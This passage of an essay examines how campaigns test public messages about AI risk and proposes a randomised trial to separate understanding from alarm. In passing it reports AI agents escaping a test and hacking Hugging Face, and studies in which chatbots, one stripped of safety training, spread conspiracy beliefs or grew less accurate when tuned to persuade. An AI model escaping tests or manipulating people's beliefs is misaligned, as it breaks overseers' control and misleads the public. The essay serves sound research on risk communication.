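The pessimistic speech did not significantly change people's willingness to sign, although it had clearly raised demand for government action. The optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness by 3 to 4 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues could not match the actual signatures to the speeches, so these results cover only what people said they would do.

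The balanced petition received 52 percent of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36 percent and the optimistic one 12 percent. The control group, by contrast, had been slightly more willing to sign the pessimistic petition than the balanced one. People with more considered views may be more likely to follow through. People may also prefer to sign something moderate, since participants in a later survey associated the balanced petition least with anger and fear and most with political correctness.

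That later survey, a couple of months after the experiment, reached 2,991 of the participants. By then, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted the government to intervene or in which policies they preferred. An American presidential election and the collapse of the German government came in between, and the reduced sample could have been too small to detect smaller effects. Still, a campaign that needs support to last until a parliamentary vote can't rely on one speech.

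### What campaign tests measure

Campaigners test messages before spending money on them, often with faster methods than a randomised experiment with a control group. One is to ask people which messages work best. Trippenbach and colleagues did this in the test where messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 messages, and participants picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act.

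This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't give them all top marks. But the ranking would look the same whether all 18 messages were powerful or all were useless. People also had to predict their own behaviour, and the petition experiment shows how wrong such predictions can be. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the winning theme might not lead to political action. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist greatly lowered the score for mental health.

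In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

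The incident happened, so participants who remembered the story correctly had learned something. However, the two rounds took place weeks apart, and Engagious had changed several other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. A dial also records approval or dismay, not what people think happened. Someone might have believed afterward that the agents had wanted to destroy humanity, and the script's references to science fiction and Hollywood may have encouraged such ideas.

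Engagious also found in July that participants supported six policies, including a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding is useful to a campaign, but it means that their support isn't evidence that they understood catastrophic risk. They may have been thinking of jobs or harm to children. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side and found its arguments weak, but a fair test of a counterargument has to use the opponents' strongest arguments.

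Other campaign tests ask people directly whether a message changed their minds. In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 people each read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence. But the pilot study had no control group, and 20 of the participants were friends and family. The answer options were also lopsided, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned".

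Wilson reports an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 for concern and calls it a moderate impact. Cohen's *f* measures how much the four texts differed from each other, and those differences were not statistically significant. It doesn't measure the impact of reading any of them, and would have been zero if all four had raised concern equally.

The question itself would be a problem even with more participants and balanced options. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) compared people's reports of how their views had changed with the results of randomised experiments. In one case, participants read about Tony Cornish, a Republican politician accused of sexual harassment. 87 percent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, learning of the accusation had almost no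 effect on Democrats' support but lowered Republicans' support by 2 points on a 7-point scale.

Graham and Coppock found that people often use a question about change to say what they think now. The Democrats meant that they didn't support Cornish, which had been true before the accusation. In the same way, someone who had worried about AI for years could tell Wilson they were "much more concerned" to say they were very concerned.

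If an experiment isn't possible, Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current view and then for the view they think they would have had without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared this two-step method with asking directly about change, using the arrival of a new COVID-19 variant as the example. When asked directly, 39 percent said they had become more concerned, versus 17 percent under the two-step method. People can still guess wrongly about what they would have thought, so the two-step method is a poor replacement for a control group.

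### Whether to choose the message that mobilises

Campaigners have a practical argument for choosing whichever message gets people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide the policy. In their view, years of extinction warnings have not produced a movement, so campaigns should start with harms that people already care about. They hope that laws prompted by those harms will also help against catastrophic risks. For example, outrage over chatbots linked to teenagers' suicides could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

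Campaigners disagree about whether to build a movement focused on catastrophic AI risk. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, has argued against building any AI safety movement, while Trippenbach and colleagues oppose one that is narrowly about catastrophic risk. Wilson wants a mass movement about catastrophic risk and considers it urgent because human-level AI may be only a few years away.

The case against choosing messages by how well they mobilise people rests on the National Research Council's 1989 view that risk communication succeeds only if people end up better informed. A campaign that chose messages this way would pick a false one over a true one if the false one got more signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of real harms "regardless of how common they may be", while acknowledging that such stories lead people to overestimate how common the harms are. A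 campaign that followed this advice could get its law passed and leave many parents greatly overestimating the danger to their children.

Mistaken beliefs can also lead to the wrong laws. People who think of AI mainly as a danger to teenagers may be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into power companies. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns on everyday harms could get no further than such measures. People who later discover that a campaign about children was mainly meant to prevent human extinction may feel deceived, even if every story in it was true.

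Campaigners can reply that choosing a subject isn't lying. No message can cover everything, and someone who worries about losing their job to AI may have good reason to. Opponents of regulation won't wait for the public to understand the issue, and if Wilson is right about the timing, there may not be time to explain it. But the urgency is disputed, so it can't justify withholding the information people need to judge how urgent the issue is.

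An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could show some people a campaign's story about a chatbot and a teenager, and others the same story with a sentence on how rare such cases are known to be. They would ask both groups how common the harm is and offer them a real petition to sign. If the extra sentence corrected people's estimates without reducing signatures, campaigners could include it. If signatures fell from 10 percent to 4, much of the campaign's success would have depended on readers not knowing how rare the harm was, and campaigners would have to decide whether they still wanted signatures gained that way.

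## A trial that can tell understanding from alarm

Most experiments on AI warnings have compared people who read a warning with people who did not. To separate understanding from alarm, researchers also need to test a bad warning and a message that gives people good reason to worry less.

### Four texts

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four texts of the same length.

| Text | Content |
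|---|---|
| Sound warning | AI agents sometimes break out of tests, according to a laboratory that picked its tests at random and published every result |
| Weak warning | The same danger in equally frightening language, supported by the plot of a film and a chatbot's statement that it wants power |
| Reassuring message | A different AI harm is rarer than most people think, with good evidence |
| Unrelated text | The history of the bicycle |

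For the reassuring message, researchers need a harm that most people overestimate and whose frequency is known. They could find one with a survey beforehand, which might show, for example, that people greatly overestimate the share of last year's layoffs that employers blamed on AI.

Comparing the sound warning with the unrelated text measures the warning's total effect, including learning, fear and the effect of simply thinking about AI. The weak warning has the same subject, conclusion and tone as the sound one, so any difference between the groups that read them must come from the evidence. If Ruth would become equally worried after reading either, she is not responding to the quality of the arguments. Comparing the weak warning with the unrelated text measures how much a frightening text moves people without giving them a good reason.

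The reassuring message tests whether people lower their estimates when the evidence supports doing so. Reassurance about layoffs should not make people less worried about escaping agents, and researchers can check whether it does because all participants answer questions about both harms.

Learning about a risk sometimes makes people fear it less or judge it to be smaller. An American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about 1 in 3.5 million, but more than 40 percent of Americans have consistently thought that they or a relative were likely to be victims. In *Putting Terror in Its Place*, Silverman, Kent and Gelpi (2022) gave people facts about how this risk compares with others. Fear fell to about its level before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and was still that low two weeks later. Krause, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) found that the more people learned about terrorism,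 in university courses or ten-minute video lectures, the smaller they judged the threat, while the control groups' judgments did not change.

Researchers can compare upward and downward corrections fairly by measuring what share of the gap to the true figure people close. Suppose participants think agents break the rules in 5 percent of the laboratory's tests, when the true figure is 15 percent. They also think employers blamed AI for 30 percent of layoffs, when the true figure is 10 percent. If the sound warning raises the first estimate to 10 percent and the reassuring message lowers the second to 20 percent, people have closed half of each gap. If the estimates end at 13 and 28 percent, people have closed 80 percent of the first gap but only 10 percent of the second, which means they accept bad news much more readily than good news.

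Changing one's beliefs equally in both directions is not enough to show understanding, though, because gullible people do that too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot whose safety training had been removed. The chatbot argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for them, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against them.

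### How to make a warning weak

Researchers often choose weak arguments by testing which ones people dislike, according to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*. Using that method here would make the trial circular. If the weak warning contained only arguments that readers had already found unconvincing, the sound warning would do better even with an audience that could not tell good evidence from bad. A panel of AI experts, including sceptics, should therefore rate the arguments in advance by how much they ought to persuade a reader.

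The weak and strong arguments should also predict the same harm. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that classic persuasion experiments did not separate the strength of an argument from how good or bad its predicted consequences were. If the strong argument predicted attacks on hospitals and the weak one predicted spam, readers could react differently to the two without noticing anything about the evidence.

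The two warnings also need about the same number of factual claims. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points when it gave facts without being told to persuade, but by only 3.8 points when it had to persuade without evidence. People evidently respond to facts, but they may respond just as much to statements that only look like facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with debating champions and other human persuaders. The average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

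The weak warning would test judgment better if it used bad reasoning rather than false facts, because readers can spot bad reasoning in the text itself. Ruth can notice that a film plot proves nothing about real AI systems, but she can't tell from the text alone whether an incident in a named laboratory took place. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. If the weak warning relied on invented incidents and people believed it, the result would mainly show that they had no way to check. Researchers could add a fifth group with false facts to measure how vulnerable people are to lies.

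Participants' ratings are a poor way to check whether the weak warning is weak. In the conspiracy experiment, people rated the chatbot's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theories and 3.84 when it argued against them.

### Checking the message as well as the audience

If researchers wrote the quiz from the text, a reader who remembered a false warning perfectly would get full marks despite having learned something false, so the answer key has to come from independent sources. Someone also has to check every claim in the sound warning and the reassuring message before participants read them.

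This matters most when campaigners have picked the message for its effect on audiences. The largest relevant study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with 19 language models set up to move them towards a given opinion. An AI system with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84).

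Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | From 78% to 62% for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
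| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The top row is the oddest, since the models were told to use high-quality facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, chatbots made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The averages were about 6 claims and 16 percent.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people, so an honest warning need not be less persuasive than a dishonest one. But AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones. A campaign that tests 50 versions of a warning and keeps the most persuasive could end up with one of the less accurate versions, even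 if nobody meant to mislead.

Checking each claim separately is still not enough, because true statements can add up to a false impression. Costello and colleagues also told a chatbot to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points when told to argue for them, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them, and could still lower belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against them. But even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, arguing for a theory raised belief by about 5 points. The expert panel should therefore read each text as a whole, write down what an ordinary reader would conclude, and compare that with the evidence.

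### Guessing what the researchers want

Anyone who reads a frightening article and then has to rate their fear can guess what the researchers expect. These demand effects should be about the same for the sound and the weak warning, so they mostly cancel when researchers compare the two, but not when they compare either warning with the article on the history of the bicycle.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, showed how to estimate limits on how much participants' guesses about what researchers want affect their answers. Researchers tell some participants that they expect high answers and others that they expect low ones. If people's own guesses influence them less than these open statements do, the answers they would have given without any guessing lie between the two results. In 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger,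 the high and low groups' answers differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations when the researchers stated their expectations mildly. The difference was 0.6 with a blunt version beginning "You will do us a favor if you".

Suppose the sound warning raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations compared with the unrelated text, and that in each group, readers who heard the mild "high" statement report 0.13 more concern than those who heard "low". Comparing warning readers who heard "low" with unrelated-text readers who heard "high" gives the smallest possible effect, and the reverse gives the largest. The effect without demand then lies between 0.07 and 0.33. With the blunt statements, the range would be −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to be useful. De Quidt and colleagues think the mild version is enough for most studies. In trials with many groups, they suggest adding the statements to only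 some of them, which here could be the sound warning and the unrelated text.

Other evidence is also fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. Telling some of them the hypothesis did not change the results. Even paying people to confirm it made no detectable difference on average, though it did in some cases. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough.

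People may instead miss the hints because they barely read the survey, as the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) suggests. In one of the online panels that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth used, about 65 percent of participants failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more strongly to the statements. A trial about understanding needs people who read the text, so it might have larger demand effects than these averages suggest. Researchers should run the attention check before they assign the texts, so that it can't remove different kinds of people from different groups.

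### How many people

The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect where there is none to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. The 2 is included because both groups' averages vary by chance. For a *d* of 0.2, the formula gives 15.68 / 0.04, or about 390 people per group.

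That is too few for this trial. Suppose the sound warning raises perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations and the weak warning by 0.2. With 390 people per group, researchers would probably detect both effects, but the trial has to detect the difference between them, which is only 0.1. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or about 1,570 per group. A group size of 390 would give researchers a 29 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would most likely find none and wrongly conclude that readers can't tell good evidence from bad.

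Comparing the rise after the sound warning with the fall after the reassuring message takes even more people. The rise and the fall are each a difference between two averages, so the comparison includes chance error from four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed per group. To detect a difference of 0.1 between the rise and the fall, researchers would need at least 3,100 people per group. With 1,600 per group, or 6,400 in total, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.15.

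### Before the reading and a month later

Asking people the same questions before and after the reading makes the results more precise, because researchers can account for each person's starting point. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, recommended doing this whenever possible. It can cut the sample needed to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 by 40 to 80 percent, according to Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They tested the advice on 13,163 Americans and found that the early questions made effects slightly smaller, but thought the gain in precision was usually worth it. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* adds that this gain assumes the extra questions don't reduce the number of participants.

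Early questions can also distort a test of learning, because people who have just taken a quiz about AI agents know what to look for in the article and may learn more from it than ordinary readers would. Researchers could give the early questions to a random half of each group and check whether the effects differ between the halves. With 800 people in each half, they would reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more, so they could rule out a large distortion but not a small one.

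A second survey a month later shows how much of the effect lasts. In the AISI experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 study waited five to ten months, and the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points. If 40 percent of a 0.3 effect survives, detecting the remaining 0.12 takes about 1,090 people per group, so a trial that began with 1,600 per group could lose 30 percent of them and still detect it.

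People who read the weak warning can't take part in this comparison, because researchers should correct its bad arguments the same day. Such corrections can work well. After Costello and colleagues had a chatbot rebut its own false claims, participants' belief in the conspiracy theories was 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation.

Frightened or annoyed readers may be less willing to come back. Suppose 90 percent of the bicycle readers return, but only 80 percent of those who read the sound warning. Researchers can remove the most worried ninth of the returning bicycle readers, so that both groups have lost 20 percent, and calculate the effect. They then repeat the calculation, removing the least worried ninth instead. If the warning never made anyone stay who would otherwise have left, the effect on people who would have returned after reading either text lies between the two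 results. For participants who answered the early questions, researchers can also use those answers in place of missing later ones, which assumes that the text had no effect on those who left. The AISI team did this for the 2 to 4 percent who left during its main experiments, and its key results held.

Before collecting any data, researchers should publish a plan (a preregistration) that includes the main comparison, the quiz's answer key, the panel of experts and the rules for handling dropouts. It should also include a method of correcting for chance findings, since comparing each of three texts with the unrelated one on six outcomes takes 18 tests. Researchers should define in the plan which results would count as learning, because they may otherwise be tempted to call any rise in concern "awareness" afterwards.

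### What the results would mean

The six outcomes are quiz scores on the text's subject, ability to tell true claims from false ones (*d′*), average risk estimates, the difference between risk estimates with and without a stated action, trust, and support for policies. The table shows the expected patterns relative to the unrelated text.

| | Learning | Alarm | Fatalism | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
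| Knowledge | Rises | Little change | May rise | Little change, or falls |
| Discrimination | Rises | Little change | May rise | Little change, or falls |
| Mean risk | Moves towards the evidence, up or down | Rises for all harms | Rises or stays high | Falls for all harms, including serious ones |
| Gap with and without action | Follows the evidence about the action | No consistent change | Shrinks although risk stays high | Shrinks because little risk seems left to remove |
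| Trust | Rises for reliable sources, falls for unreliable ones | Falls for most institutions | Falls for those that would have to act | Rises whatever their record |
| Policy support | Changes for relevant policies | Rises for anything protective | Falls, or stays flat despite the higher risk | Falls, even for useful safeguards |

Learning should also produce a larger change after the sound warning than after the weak one, while alarm should produce about the same change after both.

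Several combinations of results would remain ambiguous. For example, if the gap shrinks while perceived risk stays high, readers may have become fatalistic, or they may have correctly learned that the action wouldn't work.

If the sound and the weak warning have equal effects, readers may have ignored the evidence. Some may also have already known the evidence in the sound warning, and so had no reason to change their views further. Others may have treated the film plot as an illustration and relied on what they already believed. Asking people afterwards what evidence the text gave would separate those who missed it from those who noticed it and didn't care.

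Quiz scores could also rise while risk estimates stay the same, perhaps because readers learned how an agent escaped but decided the company had fixed the problem.

If participants raise their estimates for every harm, they may be alarmed or they may be making a sensible inference. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which harms the evidence bears on, such as fraud, and which it barely bears on, such as errors in medical scans.

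Estimates of the chance of extinction are the hardest to interpret. Suppose readers of the sound warning raise their estimate from 2 to 6 percent, while readers of the weak warning stay at 2. The first group has evidently responded to the evidence, but nobody can say whether they raised their estimate too much or too little.
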